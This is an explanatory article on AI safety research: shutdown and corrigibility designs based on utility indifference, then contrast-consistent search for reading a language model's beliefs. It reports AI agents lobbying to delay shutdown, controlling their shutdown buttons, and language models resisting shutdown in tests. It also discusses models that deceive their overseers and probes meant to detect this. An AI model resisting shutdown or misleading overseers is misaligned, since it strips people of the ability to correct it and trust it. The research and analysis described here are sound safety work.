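Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

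Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If we ignore discounting and later trips, Q-learning assigns stepping outside a value of 1, the value of the robot's best action there, even when a person then carries the robot in. Sarsa assigns it 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if people can interrupt it while it learns and its behaviour still approaches what would be best for the task without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa needs a simple change. Interruptions bias Sarsa because it uses the next action to calculate its target, so the natural remedy is to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealised agent,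 too powerful for any computer to run, can have the property in deterministic environments.

The proofs require the interruption to override the robot's actions, so that going in seems to the robot like its own decision. Some interruptions must fail at first so that the robot explores enough, with the failure rate falling towards zero. For Q-learning, the number of states must also be finite, and the robot must be able to reach any state from any other.

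The phrase "big red button" in popular accounts comes from the researchers' abstract, and it suggests more than they proved. Their result concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. They treat the mechanism for interrupting the agent as part of the agent and assume that it works. The agent also learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no more reason to keep the button working than Armstrong's earlier agents had.

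### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Holtman presented an indifference design as satisfying all five of the 2015 conditions and a sixth. Holtman attributed part of the earlier negative conclusion to the model behind it, which placed the agent's utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing could alter it. An agent modeled this way has no reason to protect its utility function, including the part that governs shutdown.

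Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which the reward for each petrol car is -2. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay. When people press the button, the correction gives the agent a reward equal to the value of continuing under the old rewards minus the value of continuing under the new ones. With the correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, doesn't lobby, and switches to electric cars after the press.

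The agent still behaves oddly, because it can predict exactly when the button press will come but invests as if there will never be one. In one run, it spends the last step before the press improving its petrol line and never uses the improvement. In another, it could give up one car at step 3 to stop a process that will disable electric-car production at step 10. It doesn't, and the factory ends up idle.

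Holtman therefore added the sixth condition, that the agent must maintain whatever it will need to perform acceptably after a press. The agent incurs a penalty of 10,000 whenever its expected performance after a press drops below a set minimum, and this penalty makes it give up the car. If it builds a helper to run a second petrol line, it now chooses one that it can stop.

But the penalty protects only finished cars, because those are all that the rewards measure after the button is pressed. A helper that makes only petrol engines could carry on forever. To meet the condition on successors in general, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will prefer helpers they can stop, because the agents may want to give those helpers other work later. The assumption is plausible, but it concerns the condition that had caused the most trouble in 2015. The claim to have met all five conditions is therefore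 weaker for this one, the fourth, than for the others.

### Bob's walk to Tower Bridge

In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong described finding a solution within minutes, then learning that it was Armstrong's idea with a known fix for the coin problem. The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of letting people switch an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch, and asked why Yudkowsky and Soares's book seemed to treat that problem as open.

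The comment illustrates the method with two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device works out how far Bob is from each place and adjusts his reward to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

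Suppose Alice presses the button two hours before midnight. The bridge would have earned Bob £100. The cathedral earns him £90 plus the £10, so he has no reason to hide from Alice or to grab the button. Traffic jams don't change this, because the device uses the conditions at the time she presses the button.

Suppose that just before the press Bob could have chosen a different route, one minute slower to the bridge but only 12 minutes from the cathedral. If Alice doesn't press, this route earns him £99. If she does, he reaches the cathedral with 108 minutes to spare, but the device deducts £9 because he was closer to the cathedral than to the bridge, leaving him with £99 again. He loses £1 either way, so he won't take the route, however likely Alice is to press. The commenter acknowledged this and wrote that Bob wouldn't spare even a second.

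Bob's refusal to prepare violates Holtman's sixth condition, and the same trait means he also fails the fourth of the original conditions. If Bob could send a friend to the bridge in his place, he would choose the fastest walker, even one who had no radio and would never hear about the change of plan. Alice would lose a few minutes, but on a building site full of driverless machinery the same behavior could kill people.

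### Limits on any form of indifference

Another argument from LessWrong shows that every way of constructing indifference has a drawback. It concerns two conditions that both seem reasonable. The weak indifference condition applies to an event the agent is not supposed to care about, such as a button press. It says the agent should prefer one action to another if that action leads to more utility both when the event happens and when it doesn't. The sane bets condition says that if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility.

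The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which the agent is supposed to be indifferent about. The agent bets on the winner by sending a courier to one of the countries. The courier is such a persuasive pacifist that whichever country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
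|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The sane bets condition requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third row to the second and the first to the fourth, because in each case it does 0.1 better whoever wins. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions in every situation.

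An agent built on the 2015 formula makes unreasonable bets. It would accept a wager that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million paperclips if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. The double indifference post acknowledges the same problem in its own design. Causal indifference also leads to unreasonable bets, because it gives the press and no-press cases fixed weights instead of their real probabilities.

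People can reasonably disagree about how much this matters. One reader of the proof did not want an AI to make contingency plans for doing well after its own shutdown. Another doubted that indifference was desirable, since a shutdown can be a sign that things have gone badly. The proof's author agreed that neither condition had to hold without exception, and thought a good design should break one of them in a limited and predictable way.

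*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proved three more general theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown buttons. Roughly, an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient agent will give up something now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

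A compensated agent avoids the first result by having no preference either way. The second result suggests that this indifference is fragile, because any small improvement to one of two outcomes creates a preference in an agent that was exactly indifferent between them. Something has to keep restoring the indifference, which is why the device in Bob's case does its calculation when the button is pressed. Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to design, since an agent that leaves its button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. A quick look through the conditions found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to remove by training.

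A commenter on Arbital objected to the whole approach. In the commenter's view, people studied corrigibility on a hunch that an agent aware it could be wrong would accept correction, out of a kind of intellectual humility that nobody can yet model. The commenter argued that indifference neither explains nor produces this humility and only treats some symptoms of its absence. The objection holds even if every repair works, because an indifferent agent lets people correct it without taking the correction as evidence that it was wrong.

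### Whether the models describe real systems

The 2015 results concern agents that maximise expected utility, which several participants in the 2025 discussion thought a poor description of real agents. People, states and language models all depart from it. One participant noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows it is an AI running on a computer among programmers, and so seemed to fit Arbital's description of an AI that should already be trying to avoid shutdown, yet it caused little trouble of that kind. Others replied that such models might still be too weak to show the behaviour, or too good at recognising tests.

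Thornley's theorems answer part of this, because they cover a wider class than expected-utility maximisers. They still need assumptions, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these don't support the conclusion that a dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something foul it has picked up, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent with some respect for people's wishes would not treat ignoring the request as a neutral act.

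Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses the theorems to argue for existential risk must also show that advanced agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it. This is a fair demand on an argument about how likely disaster is. It applies less to the original design problem, where the programmers want a shutdown button because they may have given the agent the wrong goals and so can't count on it to respect their wishes.

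The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions seem to account for much of the behaviour, though nothing in the task was dangerous.

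Thorstad also complains that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a "safety tax" of lower performance. The example is a method that trains agents never to prefer a longer run to a shorter one. On a small grid, an agent collects coins for two moves, or for five if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventionally trained agent often delays shutdown and collects both coins, while an agent trained with this method chooses the longer and shorter runs equally often. Adding coins that can be reached only in the longer run makes the
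second agent's loss arbitrarily large. But the agent can get those coins only by postponing its own shutdown, so part of the tax is the loss of coins from behaviour that the training is meant to remove. The example also doesn't apply to utility indifference, under which an agent pursues its normal goal as hard as it would without a shutdown button.

### The narrow problem and the broad one

The evidence favours the method's defenders on the narrow problem of stopping an agent from trying to control its shutdown button. If the agent has an explicit utility function, compensation that uses causal counterfactuals and is updated as events unfold removes that incentive. The coin example doesn't refute this version, and the critics' remaining objections are mostly about other behaviour. The agent will still make terrible bets about its own shutdown, so "solved" describes the incentive problem better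 than the agent as a whole.

The broad problem is to build a useful agent that also prepares for shutdown, creates only successors that people can stop, and leaves its overseers able to judge when to shut it down. No version of indifference achieves all of this. Causal indifference comes closest, but it relies on a good definition of shutdown and does not stop an agent from misleading people when that helps with its ordinary work. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that would guarantee obedience, vigilance and caution together. Applied directly, however, it needs the person's true utility function, and designers who had that could build an agent to maximise it instead.

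## Contrast-consistent search: looking for a model's beliefs without labels

An off switch protects people only if they know when to press it, and an AI may have information about its situation that they lack. Some alignment research tries to extract that information from the AI itself. One such method for language models, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones by the activations they produce in the model, without examples that people have labelled as true or false.

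### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI operates the building's machinery. It relies on a predictor, which takes a camera feed and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by its forecast video. But the diamond can look safe in the video even if the plan swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computations, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the model contains but its output doesn't reveal.

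The natural remedy is to train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The trainers would use simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that the reporter's answers stay truthful in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the person, and the trainers have no reliable labels for those cases.

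Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If the trainers label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, the direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, considers the problem central to alignment.

Language models raise the same difficulty. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. In *24*, a podcast episode on aligning superintelligent AI hosted by Filan (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said many people shared his belief that human feedback would stop working as systems improved, because it relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing.

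### Why leave out the labels

An unsupervised method uses no human answers, so it can't learn to copy them. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, also argued in a post for alignment researchers that such a method works the same way whether or not people can answer a question, so its success on questions they can check is some evidence of how well it does on the rest.

Even without labels, the search can pick up human opinion, because a language model learns from human writing and its activations may represent what people would say about a question as well as the true answer. One commenter on Burns's post also doubted that labels were the real obstacle, arguing that if a model represents truth in a very simple way, a supervised probe that favours simple solutions should find it too. The commenter thought the important question was how simple that representation is. Burns partly agreed, but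 hoped that enough logical requirements could identify the truth even where simplicity could not.

CCS uses just one logical requirement. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. Burns expected few other features of a text to behave this way.

### How the search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start by turning each question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". One must be true and the other false, but the method doesn't use the correct answer. They run both texts through the language model without changing it and record its activations at the end of each text.

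The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, so a probe could separate them perfectly just by detecting "Yes". To prevent this, CCS normalises the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's average activations from those of every text in the group.

Suppose a toy network has one activation, and the right answer is yes to a first question and no to a second. The "Yes" texts produce activations of 12 and 8, and the "No" texts produce 1 and 5, so before normalisation the activation mostly shows which word ends the text. Normalisation subtracts each group's average, which is 10 for the "Yes" texts and 3 for the "No" texts. This leaves 2 and −2 for the "Yes" texts and −2 and 2 for the "No" texts. Both true statements now have the value 2, and both false ones have −2.

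A linear probe then converts the normalised activations of each text into a probability that the text is true. With a weight of 1.5 and no constant, 2 becomes about 0.95 and −2 becomes about 0.05. If p+ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p− the probability for the "No" text, training looks for the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = (p+ + p− − 1)² + min(p+, p−)²

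The squared sum penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The minimum penalises low confidence, since it is small only when at least one text gets a probability near 0.

| Probe's answers to a pair | p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Both probably true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
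| Both certainly false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. One that always answers 0.5 is consistent, and one that always answers 0 has no confidence penalty. Even with both terms, a probe can do moderately well while ignoring its input. If it gives every text the same probability p, its loss is (2p − 1)² + p², which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), a forum post that re-examines the method, uses 0.2 as a baseline because a probe with a higher loss does worse than one that gives this constant answer.

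Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the version with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they average p+ and 1 − p−, and take a result above 0.5 as a yes.

That last step has a problem, because a probe that gets every answer right can have the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong. Reversing the sign of the weights and the constant turns every probability p into 1 − p. A pair scored 0.95 and 0.05 becomes 0.05 and 0.95, and its loss is still 0.0025. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups without indicating which group is true.

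Burns and colleagues decided which group was the true one by calculating the accuracy both ways on each test set and reporting the higher figure. This takes a small amount of information from the labels, and it means that no score can fall below 50%. Their appendix outlines an alternative without labels, which they didn't use in their evaluations. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that receives the joined statement is the false one, provided the model can handle such combinations.

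### What the experiments found

The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets on subjects including product reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They worded each task in about nine ways.

Their main baseline was zero-shot accuracy, or how often the model is right when asked the question directly. They strengthened this baseline by adjusting the model's answers so that each option came up half the time. As a ceiling, they used a probe trained on the correct labels.

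| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

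The four-point gain closes about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. Much of it comes from T5, and the average gain on the other four models is under two points. CCS accuracy varied much less across wordings of the task than zero-shot accuracy did, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1.

Several results suggested that the probes were detecting something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained separately on each one. In another test, the researchers used a version of DeBERTa and a text format that made the model's own output a poor guide to the answer. CCS scored 93.7% on the Amazon reviews, while the method that relied on the output scored 71.6%.

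Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods, which take the difference between the normalised activations of each pair and split these differences into two clusters. These methods scored 70.1% and 70.2%, which the researchers took as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside language models. The scores also mean that the CCS loss function, which expresses the logic of truth, added only about one percentage point.

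The test closest to the original problem tried to make a model answer wrongly while leaving its internal information intact. The researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that telescopes work using beams from the eye. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can find information that a model's answers don't show, but it comes from one model. The absurd answers hardly hurt the others, and on DeBERTa CCS lost 3.1 points while zero-shot accuracy lost 0.8. On UnifiedQA the result also depended on which part of the network CCS used. CCS stayed accurate with the encoder, which reads the text, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the decoder, which writes the answer. According to a footnote, putting correct answers before the question had much the same effect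 as putting absurd ones there. The prefix may therefore have hurt UnifiedQA because it was unlike the model's training text, not because it was misleading.

All of these figures measure how often the probe's answers were correct, since nobody had an independent record of what the models believed. On ordinary questions, the truth, the model's belief and a well-informed person's opinion are usually the same. High accuracy therefore can't show which of the three the probe has found, and the human simulator is as hard to rule out as it was in the diamond example.

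### A few bits from the truth

Burns acknowledged this gap in a post for alignment researchers and argued that it might be small. He expected a future model, far more knowledgeable than people, to have only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that obey the same logic as truth. One might represent whether a statement is true, another what a person would say, and perhaps a third what a misaligned AI would say. Features like these help a model predict text. He thought a model was unlikely to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would agree with a statement, because that is rarely useful for prediction.

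Burns gave a reason to expect the truth to be among them. Suppose a prompt contains many questions too hard for any person, each with its correct answer. A good enough predictor that can answer such questions should continue with more correct answers, and to do so it has to represent whether the earlier ones were true. He estimated a chance of about 75% to 80% that future models would represent truth in this way or that developers could easily get them to.

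If a modified CCS could list all the truth-like features, perhaps by repeatedly searching for one unlike those already found, researchers would only have to choose between them. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, is enough to choose between two features, and three bits are enough to choose among eight. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits.

He also proposed a way to get such a bit without labels. On questions that people have no idea how to answer, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%. A commenter objected that people can be confidently wrong, especially when something has deceived them. Burns answered that researchers could choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion.

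The weakest step is the assumption that there are few truth-like features. Another commenter imagined a network that stores each fact in its own activation, positive for the true statement and negative for its negation. A probe can give each activation a large positive or negative weight, and any combination of signs yields a confident and consistent answer for every contrast pair. With three facts, there are eight such probes, and only one is right about all three. With 300 facts, picking out the right probe takes 300 bits of information.

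The commenter thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected a similar result in real models because they would store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. Someone replied that a network's size limits how many features it can compute. The answer was that CCS accepts any direction in the activations that gives a low loss, even if the network doesn't compute or use a corresponding feature.

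### What the authors claimed and what readers heard

Burns and colleagues called the results "an initial step toward discovering what language models know" in their abstract. They said they had not tested CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test. They also said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether its input is true. Burns added in the post that the paper had not shown that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say, or that the method could catch a deceptive model.

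Other parts of the paper encouraged a stronger reading. Its title describes the work as discovering latent knowledge. A heading states that CCS finds "a task-agnostic representation of truth", although the text beneath it says only that CCS may do so approximately. The paper also suggests that similar techniques might detect lies by an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceit.

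Freethink's *A new AI lie detector reveals their “inner thoughts”* (2023) reported early praise for the paper. Yudkowsky called it "Very dignified work!" and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called it "spectacular". Leike was excited that the method could work where people don't know the truth, and so might work on systems smarter than humans. He offered Burns a job at OpenAI, which Burns accepted after Sam Altman, its chief executive, personally appealed to him. But Aaronson also told Freethink that the network might represent only what its training data treated as true.

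ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted Burns and colleagues' paper as a poster for 2023. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project that the research group EleutherAI set up to build on the paper. About a year after the paper appeared, the forum curator recalled people calling CCS one of the biggest advances in its area.

Some of the enthusiasm probably came from the timing. One forum commenter noted that the paper came out when eliciting latent knowledge was a new and exciting problem and many alignment researchers had high hopes for studying the insides of networks. The commenter added that the paper offered a clear mathematical treatment of truth, which people wanted to succeed. Another commenter thought many readers had badly overrated the experiments because they misunderstood what the researchers had done and why it worked. This commenter considered the ideas in Burns's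 post good but believed they had spread much further than they would have without that misunderstanding.

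## Tests showing that the search finds prominent features, not beliefs

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the model's own answers and with a supervised probe, but not with an untrained probe. They also argued that few features besides truth would satisfy the method's loss function, but did not search for others that might. Other researchers made that comparison and carried out that search in 2023.

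### Untrained probes

Fabien Roger made the missing comparison that March, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger tested untrained probes with random weights on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75%.

Random probes' accuracy comes partly from the scoring rule, which scores a probe's answers both as given and reversed, then keeps the higher result. A random probe that is right 25% of the time counts as 75% accurate. But a probe unrelated to truth would be right about half the time and gain little from this rule, so random weights must often line up partly with the difference between true and false texts.

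Collin Burns replied in the comments that the gap was still large, because going from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, and he saw their success on the easy ones as further evidence that truth is a prominent feature. He agreed that future work should use the random baseline. Both ways of counting are correct, but the logical properties of truth have to contribute much less to raise accuracy to 95% from 75% than from 50%.

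Roger also tested whether CCS had found the only good probe. Roger trained up to 20 probes in sequence, each with weights at right angles to those of the earlier ones, so that it could not reuse their directions in the activations. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, ruling out the first probe's direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Burns had hoped that a few extra bits of information would be enough to identify a model's beliefs. Roger estimated that it would take at least 20, because mixtures of good probes are often good too, and each of the 20 probes can be included or left out.

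Burns answered that probes can point in different directions and still give the same answers. Suppose, in a toy case close to one Roger gave in the discussion, that 20 activations are all 1 for every true statement and all −1 for every false one. A probe that uses any single activation then classifies every statement correctly. The 20 such probes are at right angles to one another, but they always give the same answers. The toy case also fits another of Roger's results. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, cut the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Burns thought this result suggested that the models had, in practice, just one truth-like feature.

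Burns has the stronger argument here. Roger measured how accurate the 20 probes were, but only disagreements between them would show that they were rival candidates for truth. Even if the probes agreed on film reviews, though, they might disagree on questions where people are mistaken.

Roger last compared the probes' loss, which is supposed to measure how well a probe obeys the logic of truth. On new questions it was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. The probes had overfitted, or matched their training examples too closely, and often rated both texts of a new pair true or both false. They could still get the answer right. If the correct answer is yes, and a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.99 and the "No" text 0.9, its loss is 0.89² + 0.9², or about 1.6. But the average of 0.99 and 1 − 0.9 is 0.545, which is above 0.5 and so counts as a yes.

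A prominent plot in the original paper showed neatly separated probabilities without mentioning that they came from the training data. Burns acknowledged the omission and promised to correct it. He didn't think the difference between training and test data mattered much for an unsupervised method, because researchers can always train on the questions they want answered. He also cared more about accurate groups than about the loss. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way of sorting statements, but it gives up much of the original reason for trusting the groups, which was that the probe had found something that behaves logically like truth.

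### What the loss function contributed

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. One of the original paper's two simpler methods applied it to the differences within contrast pairs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) credits Scott Emmons with pointing out that, by the original paper's figures, these two methods were 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs.

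The scores differ slightly between versions of the paper. In the version that yields these percentages, the simpler methods average 69.2% and 69.8%, against 71.2% for CCS. Because guessing scores 50%, it is fairer to compare gains over guessing, and the simpler methods achieve 91% and 93% of CCS's gain. The averages also leave out T0, on which PCA scored 58.9% and CCS 77.6%, so the loss function sometimes makes a real difference.

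Some simple algebra explains why the methods usually come out so close. Let X be the value of a "Yes" text along some direction in the activations, and Y the value of its "No" text. Normalisation makes both average zero. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write the variance of the differences, which PCA maximises, as

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

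The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the values for the two texts in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. In the toy network with values of 2 and −2 for one pair and −2 and 2 for the other, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. If both texts in each pair had the same value, it would be 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

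PCA therefore favors roughly the same features as the CCS loss, even though the logic of truth isn't built into it. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later recast CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation PCA also performs, and got similar accuracy. By the same variance formula, a feature unrelated to truth that swings between 3 and −3 has a variance of 36, so PCA would rank it above truth, which has a variance of 16.

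### A perfect loss for "banana"

Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of sorting a set of questions into two groups, there is a probe that reproduces the sorting and has a CCS loss of zero.

Suppose each question asks whether a film review is positive. Someone picks half of the text pairs at random and adds the word "banana" to the end of both texts in each pair, then adds "shed" to the texts in the remaining pairs.

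| Text ends with | Answer is "negative"? | Added word is "banana"? | Exactly one of the two? | Probe's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | No | No | No | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

The first two rows are a contrast pair, and so are the last two. In both pairs one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so the consistency term is (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0 and the confidence term is 0² = 0. To answer a question, CCS averages p+ and 1 − p−. This gives (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 for "banana" and (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 for "shed". The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, 0, while classifying every "banana" review as positive and every "shed" review as negative, whatever the reviewer thought of the film. The same construction works for any other way of dividing the questions, which proves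 the theorem.

A probe that detected only "banana" would fail because it would give 1 to both texts of a pair, making the consistency term (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1. The successful probe detects an exclusive or, a combination that holds when exactly one of two things is true. Truth has the same form here, since a text is true when either its answer is "negative" or the review is positive, but not both. A probe for truth would differ from the successful one only in combining the answer with the reviewer's opinion instead of the added word, and the loss does not favor either probe.

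A second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. Given any probe and any desired classification, it constructs a new probe that keeps the old probabilities wherever the old answer matches the desired one and replaces each probability p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term stays at 0.01, but the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by taking the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. The confidence term is then 0.01 for both probes, so the new probe produces the desired classification with the same loss as the old one.

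The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A weighted sum cannot compute an exclusive or from its two inputs. Suppose "banana" adds w₁ to the score, "negative" adds w₂, and the constant is c. The score must be positive in the first and last rows of the table, so c + w₁ and c + w₂ are both above zero, and so is their sum, 2c + w₁ + w₂. The score must be negative in the middle rows, so c + w₁ + w₂ and c are both below zero, which makes the same sum negative, a contradiction.

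A linear probe can therefore detect this combination only if the language model has already computed it and represents it along its own direction. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do this for arbitrary pairs of features. Normalisation doesn't remove the combination. In the table, the probability averages 0.5 over both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so subtracting each group's average still leaves "banana" and "shed" on opposite sides.

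The original claim was that few features *in a language model* would behave like truth. A theorem about every conceivable function can't refute that by itself, but it does show that a low loss alone is no reason to think a probe has found truth. Evidence for that has to come from experiments that show which of the many possible probes training finds.

### Inserted words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of T5. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained ten probes and kept only the one with the lowest loss. On Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) generally did at least as well as CCS, and their results varied less between starting points.

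The researchers then added "banana" or "shed" to film reviews, as in the table. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three unsupervised methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means had learned to separate the two words. CCS's results varied with its starting point, and many starting points led to a probe that identified the added word 100% of the time. A supervised probe could still judge the reviews, so the information needed to do so was still present.

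The effect varied by task and model. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the right answer on Chinchilla, because the topic remained more prominent than the added word. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes learned the added word. Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review test on Mistral-7B, a smaller and newer model, and got 53% for CCS, 51% for PCA and 94% for a supervised probe. When they clustered similar pairs and normalised each cluster separately, CCS rose to 77%, which supports the explanation that the added word had masked the review.

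Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more natural distraction than ending film reviews with the word "shed". They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. They then gave her opinion of each review, assigned at random, and asked what the model thought. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla but failed to predict whether the review was positive. On the instruction-trained T5, the effect was clear only when the prompt stated her opinion five times.

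Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that CCS had found the beliefs of a simulated person, the confusion that worried people who wanted to elicit latent knowledge. The prompt also states that everyone copies Alice, which makes her opinion a good guide to how the text will continue. The effect was also weaker in the replication. On Mistral-7B, CCS scored 56% on the reviews, but only a few of its probes had learned Alice's opinion, and most had learned neither her opinion nor the reviews' sentiment. PCA scored 68%. Probes on other models learned Alice's opinion more often, though less often than on Chinchilla.

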